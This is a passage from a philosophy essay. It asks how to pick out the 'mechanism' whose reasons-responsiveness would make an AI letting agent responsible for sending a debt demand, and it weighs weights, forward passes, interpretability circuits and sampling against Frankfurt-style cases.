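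Philosophers of science have criticized the test. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, point out that its idea of an intervention comes from a theory of causation, while parts are supposed to make up a whole rather than cause it. They argue that the theory, taken strictly, implies either that nothing is ever part of a mechanism in Craver's sense or that being a part is just a form of causing. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) answered the critics in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*. According to Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, the three have proposed a new theory, Matched Interlevel Experiments, which is meant to keep the spirit of the old one.

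A simpler problem for responsibility is that mutual manipulability picks out whatever could make a difference, including parts that stayed on standby, whereas Fischer and Ravizza need whatever actually produced the act. Black's device sits in Jones's brain. Setting it off would change how Jones decides, and making Jones lean towards Carter would switch the device from monitoring him to controlling him. The device therefore seems to pass the test in both directions, although it did nothing to produce his vote. We could repair the test by counting only parts that were active at the time. But we would still not know how much those parts could change before they became a different kind of process, and we could not apply the test until we had decided what the whole was.

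### Responsiveness of the whole agent

By 2013 McKenna had concluded that there is no principled way to individuate mechanisms. *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control* (Hu 2020) describes McKenna's example of a camera that copes with many kinds of light by using a different sub-system for each. If we hold fixed only the sub-system that took a particular picture, it is not sensitive to changes in the light, because it works in only one kind. If we add the other sub-systems, we soon have something that does everything the camera does. Similarly, a person's mechanism is either too narrow to respond to many reasons or so broad that it is "functionally equivalent to the agent".

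The example does not rule out something in between. A mechanism could include several of Jones's sub-systems and still exclude Black's computer, and Frankfurt's story requires only that exclusion. Hu accepts that we can easily tell Jones's sub-systems from Black's computer, but objects that the notion of a mechanism is then ad hoc, since its only purpose is to let us ignore Black.

R. Jay Wallace objects that mechanisms are the wrong place to look for responsibility, because the person "seems to drop out of view". Fischer replies that it is still the person who is responsible, partly because of how her own mechanism operates. Hu thinks that this reply leaves a dilemma:

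- The mechanism may lie below the level of the person, as the firing of nerve fibres lies below the feeling of pain. Nerve fibres do not feel pain, and a mechanism of this sort does not respond to reasons. It only enables the person to respond, so it is no longer obvious why its properties should make her responsible.
- The mechanism may instead be a part of the person that does respond to reasons, as a research group can make a discovery on behalf of its university. The link with responsibility is then clear. But saying that this part could have responded differently sounds very much like saying that the person could have done otherwise, which Fischer and Ravizza wanted to avoid.

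Several philosophers therefore ascribe responsiveness directly to the agent, including McKenna (2013), Manuel Vargas, and Dana Nelkin, who has developed the approach with David Brink. They have to explain how Frank Zappa can be responsive to reasons while the demon is in the studio. One way, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to leave the demon out of the counterfactual, as Fischer does, but ask how Frank himself would respond rather than how his mechanism would.

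Fischer and Ravizza can justify subtracting the demon by saying that he played no part in the mechanism, but an agent-based theory needs another reason. Hu describes one from the new dispositionalists, who think that abilities are much like dispositions. A fragile glass packed in polystyrene will not break when someone hits it, but it is still fragile, because the packing has not altered the glass. Black's device has not altered Jones either, so he keeps his ability to vote for Carter. Critics reply that this ability is too general to make him responsible for a particular vote. Accepting this view also means giving up Frankfurt's lesson, since it implies that Jones could have done otherwise.

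Neil Levy objects to the subtraction itself. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* introduces interveners who stand ready to help an agent rather than to stop her. Suppose a woman is too afraid of deep water to save a drowning child, but a device in her brain would remove the fear as soon as she tried. It seems that she can save the child, thanks to a device that has so far done nothing. Levy finds no principled reason to accept that a standby device can give someone an ability but deny that Black's can take one away. Cova (2013), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual*, answers that Frankfurt's cases still work even if an intervener's presence changes what the agent is able to do. This may save Frankfurt's argument, because Jones would be responsible despite losing an ability. But it does not help an agent-based theory, which needs Jones to have kept his responsiveness.

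Wallace's own theory relies on general capacities to grasp moral reasons and to act on them. We seem to have these capacities in mind when we treat adults, but not very young children, as responsible agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this general status from responsibility for a particular exercise of agency. The distinction matters in a case from *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022), in which Kate and Tom do much the same thing, Kate for her own reasons and Tom because someone has hypnotised him. Tom may have the same general capacities as Kate, just as a French speaker keeps the ability to speak French while asleep, so if general capacities were enough, he would be responsible too.

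A defender of general capacities can say that hypnosis suspends them. But why does hypnosis suspend Tom's capacities when ordinary distraction does not? The natural answer is that his capacities had nothing to do with how his act came about, which is a claim about the process behind it. Hu accepts something like this distinction between capacities and process. On his view, free agency depends on an agent's abilities, while a free act is one that came about in the right way, and Frankfurt's story concerns the act. This distinction seems sensible, but we still have to say which process produced the act.

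### The irrelevance challenge

All these theories, whether or not they use mechanisms, make responsibility depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Sartorio, in *Causation and Free Will*, argues that only the actual causes of an act matter to freedom. In her example, a man called Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would have refrained if he had learned that Furt had five children to support. A second man, Insensitive Frank, also shoots an enemy out of revenge, but would have done so even if he had learned that his enemy had five children to support. Neither enemy has five children, and the two acts seem to have the same sort of causes. If only actual causes matter, it is hard to see how a reasons-responsiveness theorist can hold Frank responsible and excuse Insensitive Frank.

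*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* restates the problem as a conflict between three claims:

1. Being reasons-responsive is essential to being responsible for an act.
2. A person's responsiveness to reasons that never came up is irrelevant to the causal explanation of what she did.
3. Whatever is irrelevant to the causal explanation of an act is irrelevant to responsibility for it.

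They cannot all be true, but each is plausible, and the last is close to Frankfurt's own reason for ignoring Black.

Sartorio locates responsiveness in the causes of an act. She holds that the absence of something can be a cause, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it. In her view, people act freely when the absence of sufficient reasons to refrain helps cause their acts, for a wide enough range of such reasons. The absence of five children helped cause Frank to shoot Furt, but no such absence helped cause what Insensitive Frank did. Hu explains the difference between two drug users in the same way. One takes the drug partly because nobody is offering him £500 to stop. The other is an addict, and the missing offer is not a cause of his taking it.

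The most familiar objection is that this lets in too many causes. If a man stays at home because there are no good films on, he also stays at home because no violent intruders are driving him out. Franklin's (2016) review of Sartorio's book, *Causation and Free Will*, raises a more serious difficulty about Frankfurt cases. Sartorio says that a cause makes a difference, in the sense that its absence would not have caused the same effect. But if a neuroscientist is standing by, the absence of Frank's reasons would have triggered the neuroscientist to make Frank shoot. Sartorio answers that causation does not always carry over from one step to the next, so the absence could have caused the intervention without causing the choice. Franklin compares the case to lighting a fuse that sets off a bomb, where the person who lights the fuse does blow up the house.

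We can add a difficulty about how to tell which absent reasons were causes. According to Franklin, Sartorio argues that an absent reason was a cause because Frank would have held back if it had been present. But with the neuroscientist there, Frank would have shot Furt even if that reason had been present. To find out which absences mattered, we would apparently have to set the neuroscientist aside and ask how Frank's own way of deciding would have responded to the children. Sartorio hoped to do without mechanisms, but Fischer and Ravizza introduced them to answer this very question.

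Cyr and Tognazzini offer an answer that gives up less, by distinguishing what responsibility requires from what explains it. Frank would have refrained in other circumstances because of what his mechanism is actually like. That he would have refrained is a reason to believe the mechanism is responsive, but it does not make the mechanism responsive. Franklin had objected in 2015 that if a person's mechanism can react differently, so can the person, which means that Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires an ability to do otherwise after all. Fischer now grants that responsibility requires general abilities of this kind, which are specified without the details of a person's situation, but he denies that they are what makes anyone responsible.

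*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* suggests that the state of mind behind Frank's shot explains how he would have acted. The article uses David Lewis's view that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history. If we learn that Frank is responsive, we learn that he acted on a belief he would have given up in light of new evidence. Insensitive Frank acted on a belief that no evidence could shift, which is a different and abnormal kind of state. Learning that Black is present gives us no comparable information about what caused Jones's vote, so we can still ignore Black.

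A critic could reply that this only moves the problem, since a belief's openness to evidence is also a fact about what would happen. But here we can expect to find an actual difference in how the two beliefs are connected to the rest of the person's mind. I think this answer and Cyr and Tognazzini's work well together. On both, when we change the tenant's file, the agent's responses are evidence about some feature that the system already had when it wrote the real demand.

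### Which entity is the agent?

Agent-based theories avoid the question of mechanisms most easily when it is clear who the agent is. Jones is clearly the agent in his case, so we can count everything else, including a device hidden in his brain, as outside interference. For an AI system, we would have to choose the agent first, and the candidates are much the same as those for the mechanism.

The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose the letting agency's software includes a check that overrules the model and sends a standard demand whenever the model decides to hold back a letter on an account more than 60 days in arrears. In this case the model wrote the demand itself, so the check did not need to intervene. Suppose also that, without the check, the model would have held the letter back if the file had recorded that the tenant was dead.

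If the agent is the model, the check is an outside intervener like the demon in the recording studio. Once we subtract it, the agent is responsive to the tenant's death. If the agent is the whole scaffolded system, the check is part of the agent and we can no more subtract it than we can Fred's phobia, so the agent would have sent a demand whatever the file contained.

A mechanism-based theory handles this case better. The check played no part in producing the letter, so we can leave it out of the mechanism, whether the agent is the model or the whole system. Agent-based theories therefore turn the difficulty into a question about which entity is the agent, and they give up a useful distinction. Sartorio's theory faces the same question, because it concerns the reasons and absences of reasons on which *an agent* acts, and much of a letter's causal history has nothing to do with any agent's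 reasons.

### Four tests for a candidate

None of these proposals gives us a rule that we could simply apply to an AI system. But we can draw up a list of four tests from the texts, although their authors do not set them out as a list. To count as the mechanism behind an act, a candidate must meet these conditions:

1. It produced the act.
2. We can hold it fixed while the reasons vary.
3. It distinguishes acts for which an agent is responsible from acts for which the agent is not.
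4. We can choose it independently of the verdict we want.

The requirement that the candidate produced the act comes from Frankfurt. It excludes Black's device, the letting agency's idle check, and the capacities that Tom had but did not use under hypnosis. By itself it does not exclude much, since the weights, the tenant's file and the electricity supply all contributed to the demand.

The requirement that we can hold the candidate mechanism fixed comes from Fischer and Ravizza's definitions. McKenna's camera fails this requirement if we pick out only the sub-system that took the picture. A candidate mechanism for the letting agent also fails it if we cannot describe the mechanism without mentioning what was in this tenant's file.

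A candidate mechanism as broad as "whatever goes on in the brain" will not distinguish acts a person is responsible for from other acts. For the letting agent, we should be suspicious of any candidate that operates in the same way when the agent works from the file and when an intruder has taken control of the agent.

The independence requirement comes from the case of Brown, where Fischer and Ravizza seem to have chosen the mechanism to protect their theory, and from Conee and Feldman's demand for a principled solution to the generality problem. Fischer's method of working from clear cases to unclear ones makes independence compatible with the previous requirement. We need some verdicts to check whether a candidate separates responsible acts from others, and the clear cases provide them.

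People agree on many cases in which a human was responsible for an action and many in which one was not. For AI systems, nearly everyone would agree that the system was not responsible in some cases, such as a corrupted file or a hijacked account, but there is no case in which everyone agrees that it was. We therefore have to take the positive cases from human action and say that we are doing so. We should also choose a candidate mechanism before we start changing the tenant's file, and keep to it even if the result is unwelcome.

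## The weights and the single forward pass

If we have to choose a mechanism before we change the tenant's file, the weights are an obvious choice, because changing the file does not change them. They are also the broadest candidate inside the model, since it uses the same weights to produce every letter, poem and refusal. The narrowest is a single forward pass, which produces one token in a fraction of a second. Circuits, the pathways inside the network that contribute most to a particular output, fall in between. Engineers can describe all of these far more exactly than anyone can describe human practical reasoning, but the exactness helps less than one might expect.

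### The weights

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein explain how developers train a network's weights. Developers show the network the opening of an existing text and have it assign probabilities to the next token. They adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and they repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Afterwards they usually fine-tune the model. Typically, people or other AI systems rate its answers, and the developers adjust the weights again to make highly rated answers more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish the weights, which hold what the model has learned, from *activations*, the temporary numbers the network computes while processing a particular text.

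The weights stay the same while people use the model. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a model does not learn from its users in real time, and that any change in its behaviour during a conversation lasts only for that conversation. So when we imagine that the file had recorded the tenant's death, we can keep all the weights the same. A person's brain changes a little whenever she learns something, so no human mechanism is as easy to hold fixed.

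David Chalmers nevertheless rejects the model as the answer to a related question, which is what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, and not an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons he gives against the model:

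1. A model is abstract. It is a function that an architecture and a set of weights define, and it could exist without anyone ever running it.
2. A model does not change over time, whereas whatever we talk to changes in the course of a conversation.
3. Even when someone does run a model, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it.

Chalmers is looking for an interlocutor, so we cannot assume that his reasons carry over to mechanisms.

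Abstractness does count against the weights, because a list of numbers on a disk does nothing by itself. We can easily fix this by saying that the mechanism is the *running* of these weights on some computer, and that the computer can change from one step to the next. In an example of Chalmers's that Beckmann and Butlin repeat, one step of a conversation runs in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that we are talking to a particular machine, because three machines are involved, but the same kind of mechanism can operate in all three places.

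Fischer and Ravizza need a mechanism that stays the same while the reasons vary, so on their account it is an advantage that a model never changes. This would be a problem if a mechanism had to develop over time, as a partner in conversation does, but they do not require that.

The variation in behaviour is a serious problem, though. If the same weights behave very differently under different instructions, we can infer hardly anything from their general behaviour about how they behaved in the letting agency.

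### One verdict for every output

Suppose that a debt charity uses the same model to manage repayments, with instructions to look for signs of hardship. Under those instructions, the model holds back a letter to a debtor very like our tenant because she is in intensive care. In the letting agency, the instructions mention only arrears, and the demand goes out. Fischer and Ravizza did not write about such cases, but if the weights are the mechanism, their definitions apply to the letting agency's demand as follows:

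1. The demand came from the running of these weights.
2. The same kind of mechanism operates wherever these weights run, whatever the instructions, the file or the user.
3. In the debt charity, the agent has sufficient reason not to send a demand, recognises it, and holds the letter back because of it.
4. Weak reactivity requires only one scenario of this sort.
5. So the mechanism behind the letting agency's demand is weakly reactive.

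We could replace the demand with almost any other output. We would need a scenario in which the model withholds *that* output for a good reason, and there are so many possible instructions that such a scenario nearly always exists. If none does, we can rely on Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is "all of a piece".

Regular receptivity does not follow so directly, because extra scenarios can disrupt an understandable pattern. With suitable instructions, the model might recognise illness as a reason when it plays a nurse and ignore it when it plays a heartless landlord in a novel. Fischer and Ravizza's outside interviewer might find this pattern understandable once she knew about the instructions, or she might see no pattern. But she would be judging the same weights over the same range of instructions for every letter, so she would have to reach the same conclusion about each one.

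A stricter standard of responsiveness, such as Steadman's, does not help. The model may well react to a wide range of reasons at the debt charity, and those scenarios would also count towards its responsiveness at the letting agency. If the standard were strict enough for the model to fail, the model would fail it for every output, including the charity's most considerate letters.

It is better to reject the premise that the same kind of mechanism operates wherever these weights run. The weights operate whenever the model writes anything, including when an intruder controls the agent with his own text. A defender of the weights can reply that a person also does nearly everything with one brain, and that ordinary practical reasoning is a very broad kind too. But practical reasoning does not operate when Black's computer takes over, so it can separate the acts Jones is responsible for from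 the others. We could exclude the intruder by defining the mechanism as "these weights, running under the agency's instructions", but then the instructions are part of the mechanism and we have moved to a narrower candidate.

The weights therefore pass three of the four tests. They helped to produce the demand, we can hold them fixed exactly, and nobody can pick different weights to suit a verdict, since there is only one set. But they fail the fourth, because treating them as the mechanism does not separate acts for which the agent is responsible from other acts. If the interviewer is satisfied with the overall pattern, we conclude that the letting agency's demand came from a responsive mechanism. This conclusion is of little interest to the tenant, because it is only about what the model can do in some situation. We would have reached it even if the agency had told the model to ignore everything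 in the file except the balance.

### One token through the network

To judge the single forward pass, we need to know what happens in one. Suppose the unfinished letter reads "Your account is 74 days in", and the model is about to produce the next word. It processes the last token, "in", as follows:

1. *Embedding.* The model looks up a long list of numbers that stands for "in". At this stage the list is the same wherever the word occurs, and it contains nothing about accounts or days.
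2. *Attention.* In the first layer, the model adds information from the earlier tokens to this list.
3. *Perceptron.* A small network inside the layer, called a multi-layer perceptron, works on the list by itself. It combines the information that the list now contains and adds related information that the model learned in training.
4. *Further layers.* The model repeats the attention and perceptron steps in each layer, with different weights every time. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers.
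5. *Output.* The model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "arrears" gets a high one.

Beckmann and Butlin use the words "Michael Jordan plays" to illustrate how the steps work together. Attention brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The perceptrons combine the two names into a representation of the man and retrieve the fact that he plays basketball. Attention then carries this fact to the position of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball".

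Attention is the only step in which information passes between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three more lists of numbers for every token, called the *query*, *key* and *value*. The value holds information from the token's position, and the key works like an index entry for that information. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's value the head adds to the current token's list. In the letter, the query for "in" might match the keys for "account" and "days", so the head would add information about overdue payments to the list for "in".

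The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when the letter gets longer, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Each pass adds its own token's keys and values to the cache and uses those of all earlier tokens. Text from the tenant's file enters the cache the same way as text the model has written, except that the software can process the file's tokens all at once because it already has them.

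A model does no computation between forward passes. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* gives the example of an answer that pauses partway through because the data centre is busy. During the pause, the model is not working out what to write next.

### Whether one token can be an act

A forward pass outputs probabilities, so it does not settle which token comes next. Even if the system always took the most probable token, it would be odd to hold anybody responsible for the word "arrears", because a sufficient reason against a single word in a letter is usually also a reason against the sentence or the letter. Similarly, people who make a threat are responsible for its third syllable only because they are responsible for the threat.

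But a single token can determine whether the tenant gets a demand. The scaffold might ask the model to answer "send" or "hold", and pass the letter to the mail system if the answer is "send". Whichever answer the model gives, there can be excellent reasons for giving the other. The shortness of the answer is no reason to deny that it is an act, since a person can accept an offer by nodding.

A single pass is also complex enough to take account of a reason. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked to complete a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers traced the effects of the model's *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined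 with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". These steps take place before the model produces the first token of its answer. A pass could presumably go through similar steps from "ventilator" to serious illness, and from serious illness to "hold".

A particular pass is difficult to hold fixed because it is a calculation on a particular text. If the file had recorded the tenant's death, the calculation would have been different, so this pass could not have occurred in a scenario that included that reason. It doesn't help to say that the same *kind* of pass would have occurred, meaning a pass through these weights. Such a pass occurs whenever the model produces a token, so this kind is as broad as the weights themselves and has the same fault.

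### What connects one pass to the next

The tenant's letter took a few hundred forward passes. If nothing connects them except the words on the page, the letter may not have come from a single process.

Beckmann and Butlin report a similar view held by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on sentience in animals and machines. Many philosophers think that a person persists over time because her memories, beliefs, desires and character do. Birch argues that successive forward passes have too little of this in common for any lasting entity to span them. In his view, only the transcript and the abstract similarity of the weights connect one pass to the next. He calls the character who seems to accompany us through a conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion". If he is right, the letter resembles one written by several hundred strangers, each of whom reads what is there and adds a word.

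Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks attention. They count the links that Llama 3 70B draws on when it predicts what follows the 101st token of a text. With 8 heads in each of 80 layers and 100 earlier tokens, there are 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links. Each link carries a list of 128 numbers, so the model can draw on about eight million numbers from the text so far. They add that the strongest models are at least 20 times as large.

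The count is less impressive than it looks, because the model computed all eight million numbers from 100 tokens and its own weights and could compute them again. Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the usual practice is to rebuild the cache from the transcript, and that the result is almost identical. Birch could therefore say that the cache is only the transcript and the weights in a more convenient form. But the strangers in the comparison see only the words, whereas a later pass also uses what earlier passes computed from those words. Whether this difference matters much depends on what the links carry, which we cannot learn by counting them.

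Beckmann and Butlin find better evidence in how a model writes poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote different words in the middle of the line, leading up to "habit". When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. Beckmann and Butlin argue that such a state has essential functions of an intention, because it forms before the act, directs it and brings about what it represents.

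Models do plan in this way, but seemingly inconsistently. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, though they may have missed some. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter standard. They count an internal state as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular word or idea later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights, and the largest could reliably plan a word ahead. It completed "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it was going to write "accountant", and when the researchers switched off the features for "accountant", it was less likely to write "an".

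Couplets were harder for these models. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often made the larger models rhyme with a different sound, but they did little to prepare for the new rhyme in the words in between. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), compared three families of models and found that information about the coming rhyme is present at the line break, more clearly in larger models. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. *What's the plan?* (2026) notes that fairly simple programs had already done well at generating poetry, so a model may not need much of a plan to rhyme. But both comparisons of model sizes found more signs of planning in larger models, and today's strongest models are much larger than any of these.

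Birch could accept this without changing his mind about the interlocutor. Keeping a planned word until the end of a line does not amount to being a character with memories and desires. But a mechanism needs much less continuity than a person does. If a state that forms when the model processes the tenant's file later directs the tone and ending of the letter, then the letter came from a process that spans many passes, and testing each pass separately would miss that process. This is still a guess about the letting agent, based on evidence from poem writing.

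Whatever we think of Birch's claim, a single pass is a poor candidate for the mechanism behind the demand. No single pass produced the letter. If the agent had only answered "send" or "hold", one pass would have been decisive, but we still could not hold it fixed. If we describe the pass as a particular calculation, it responds only to the reasons that were present, which would excuse the agent for this letter and everything else it ever writes. If we describe it as a pass through these weights, we reach the same verdict as we do for the weights. We could therefore get whichever verdict we prefer by choosing the description.

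### Pathways that change with the reasons

A better candidate, between the weights and the single pass, might be the parts of the network that processed the tenant's file. In some models, the designers divide the work explicitly by replacing the perceptron in each layer with several alternatives, called *experts*, and adding a *router* that selects which of them will process each token.

Suppose the model would route the word "deceased" in a tenant's file to different experts than the word "ventilator". If the mechanism is the set of experts that processed the input, then changing the reasons can bring in a new mechanism, and we learn nothing about the one that produced the demand. McKenna's camera, with its separate sub-systems for different kinds of light, had the same problem.

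Routing changes less than it seems to, however, because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, it affects only which weights carry out the perceptron step. All tokens go through the same attention layers, and every expert works on the same running list of numbers. Frankfurt's requirement would exclude the experts that the router did not select, since they were idle, like Black's device. But Black's device would have replaced Jones's way of deciding, whereas the router is part of how the model handles its input. If a clerk turns to a different page of the manual when a tenant has died, we count that as part of how she does her job. It seems reasonable to treat the router the same way and include all the experts it could have selected, although this brings us back to the whole set of weights.

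Models without experts have the same problem, though less neatly. Lindsey and colleagues trace circuits for one prompt at a time, and the circuit changes with the prompt. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, they found three very similar circuits with a shared multilingual core. Yet translating the prompt, which changes none of the reasons, still changed a good part of the circuit. Only 10 of the 27 features in the core were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuits for all three languages.

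McKenna's objection to very finely described mechanisms can now be stated exactly. Suppose the mechanism behind the demand is the set of features that contributed to it by more than some threshold. If the file had recorded the tenant's death, features for death would have contributed, and some of the features for arrears might have fallen below the threshold. That would be a different set and therefore a different mechanism, so a mechanism defined this way always fails the test for receptivity.

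We can escape the objection by sorting circuits according to their structure. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Dallas with Oakland, features for California took the place of features for Texas, but the model still went from a city to its state, and from the state to its capital. We could say that the same kind of circuit operated both times. Similarly, a circuit that leads from the tenant's circumstances to a decision about the letter could be the same kind of circuit whether she is ill, dead or fully paid up.

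This is a sensible way to sort circuits, and it is more precise than anything available for Fred or Judith. But the researchers grouped the features by hand and chose to describe the circuit in terms of cities and states. Someone else could describe it more narrowly, as a circuit for American geography, or more broadly, as one for looking up facts in two steps. Even when we can see inside the network, we still have to decide how general the description should be.

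### Whether there is one circuit to find

To sort circuits, we must also be able to say which one produced the output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and they could interpret each one as a combination of logical steps in more than 500 ways on average.

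The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this sort rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict and control a network. That view is harder to defend for judgments about responsibility, because two explanations could both fit everything the network has done so far but differ on which reasons the process responds to. Méloux and colleagues also accept that tiny networks may be a poor guide to language models, but they say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

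Two later studies looked for it in language models. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early model, identifies who received something in a sentence about two people. Mahale searched for the circuit using thousands of combinations of settings, all of which other researchers had used in published work. A typical pair of the resulting circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common result placed the behaviour in the network's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Still, circuits of a given size agreed with one another more than random ones would, so the searches picked up something real.

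Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three small, newer models using questions that take two steps to answer. One question about *The Lion King* requires identifying Simba first to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activity they had shown on a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer (here, Simba). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one.

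Yavuz then tried every subset of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping groups were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz drew the line between the two sets of cases after looking at some of the results, and so treats the difference as exploratory. If the difference holds up, uniqueness will be less of a problem when the agent was confident about sending the demand.

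Another of Yavuz's experiments suggests that a part can help to produce an output without responding to the particular input. A model had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 of its neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them the values they had on questions about other capitals made almost no difference. The model relied on these neurons, yet there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question. Some neurons in the letting agent might likewise be necessary for the letter but have nothing to do with this tenant.

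*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of the trouble with circuits to overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The Dallas example may be a mild case, since Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used a shortcut to "Austin" as well as the route through Texas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more precisely targeted interventions, which may well eliminate some of the rival explanations. But if two pathways both operated and each was sufficient, no experiment will show that only one of them produced the output.

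Everyone could agree on which process kept Fred at home and still argue about how to describe it. The letting agent may have no single process to describe, a problem the human cases did not raise. Suppose two pathways led to the demand and each was sufficient for it. The first depends on the whole file and would have favoured holding the letter back if the tenant had died. The second depends only on the number of days in arrears. The mechanism would respond to her death if we choose the first pathway, but not if we choose the second. We cannot dismiss either pathway as idle, as we can Black, because both were at work.

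Circuits still do better on the four tests than a single pass does. A circuit can be part of what produced the demand, and we can hold it fixed if we describe it by its structure. It might also separate responsible acts from others, since the circuit that leads from the tenant's file to the letter may differ from the one active when an intruder dictates the text. But circuits do badly on independence. There are several circuits and several ways to describe each, so people who want to blame the agent and people who want to excuse it can usually each find a choice that suits them. In the letting agency case, we can't reach a verdict until we have a reason to prefer one circuit and one description.

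Mahale committed to an analysis plan before running the main experiment. Anyone examining the letting agent could likewise choose a method of finding circuits, and a level of description, before changing the file. That would stop them from choosing a circuit to fit the verdict, but two honest teams using different methods might still find circuits that have almost nothing in common.

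## Sampling and the reasoning written before an act

A forward pass outputs probabilities, and a sampling procedure then picks a token, so neither the weights nor any circuit alone settles whether the tenant gets her letter. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they answer, which means they sample several hundred tokens before the one that sends or holds the demand. Both the sampling procedure and the written reasoning could therefore be part of the mechanism.

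### From scores to an act

The network gives every possible next token a score, which can be any number. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring token gets almost all the probability, while a high temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

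Suppose the letting agent must answer "send" or "hold". For simplicity, we ignore the payment plan and invent the scores. We start with a file that may or may not contain a note from the hospital. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "send" if the number is below the probability of "send".

| The file contains | Score for "send" | Score for "hold" | Temperature | Chance of sending | Answer if the draw is 0.05 |
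|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hospital note | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | send |
| The hospital note | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.12 | send |
| The hospital note | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | hold |
| The note and a court order against the demand | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.007 | hold |

The hospital note cuts the chance of sending from 0.73 to 0.12, so it clearly affects the process. But about one run in eight still sends the letter, and this run did because the draw was 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the same draw would have selected "hold". In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain that many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, for example the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, "hold" would be the only token left, so no draw could have sent the letter.

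### Whether the draw belongs to the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza did not write about samplers, but we can ask which version of the mechanism would be weakly reactive in their sense. A mechanism is weakly reactive if, in at least one scenario, the agent would choose differently because of a sufficient reason.

If the mechanism is only the process that produces the probabilities, it cannot meet this requirement. A court order would change its output from 0.12 to 0.007, but the definition requires a different choice, and a probability is not a choice. If we said that the agent really chose the likelier answer and that the letter went out against its choice, as when someone's hand slips, we would have to excuse every unlikely output, including those that occur regularly across thousands of tenants.

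If the mechanism also includes the sampler, with a fresh draw each time, we do not need to change the file to find evidence that the agent could have reacted. The hospital note is already a sufficient reason to hold the letter, and if we run the process again on the same file, it holds the letter 88% of the time. The evidence can therefore come from a reason the agent actually had, whereas in a deterministic process it would have to come from reasons the agent did not have.

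But the agent must also hold the letter *because of* the note. An agent that ignored its file and always had a 0.73 chance of sending would hold the letter in 27% of runs, but never for a reason. To tell the two agents apart, we have to compare the same draw with and without the note. Our agent holds the letter on any draw above 0.73, with or without the note. On a draw between 0.12 and 0.73, it holds the letter only if the note is there. So in about 70% of the runs where the note is there and the agent holds the letter, it does so because of the note. The network and sampler together are therefore weakly reactive.

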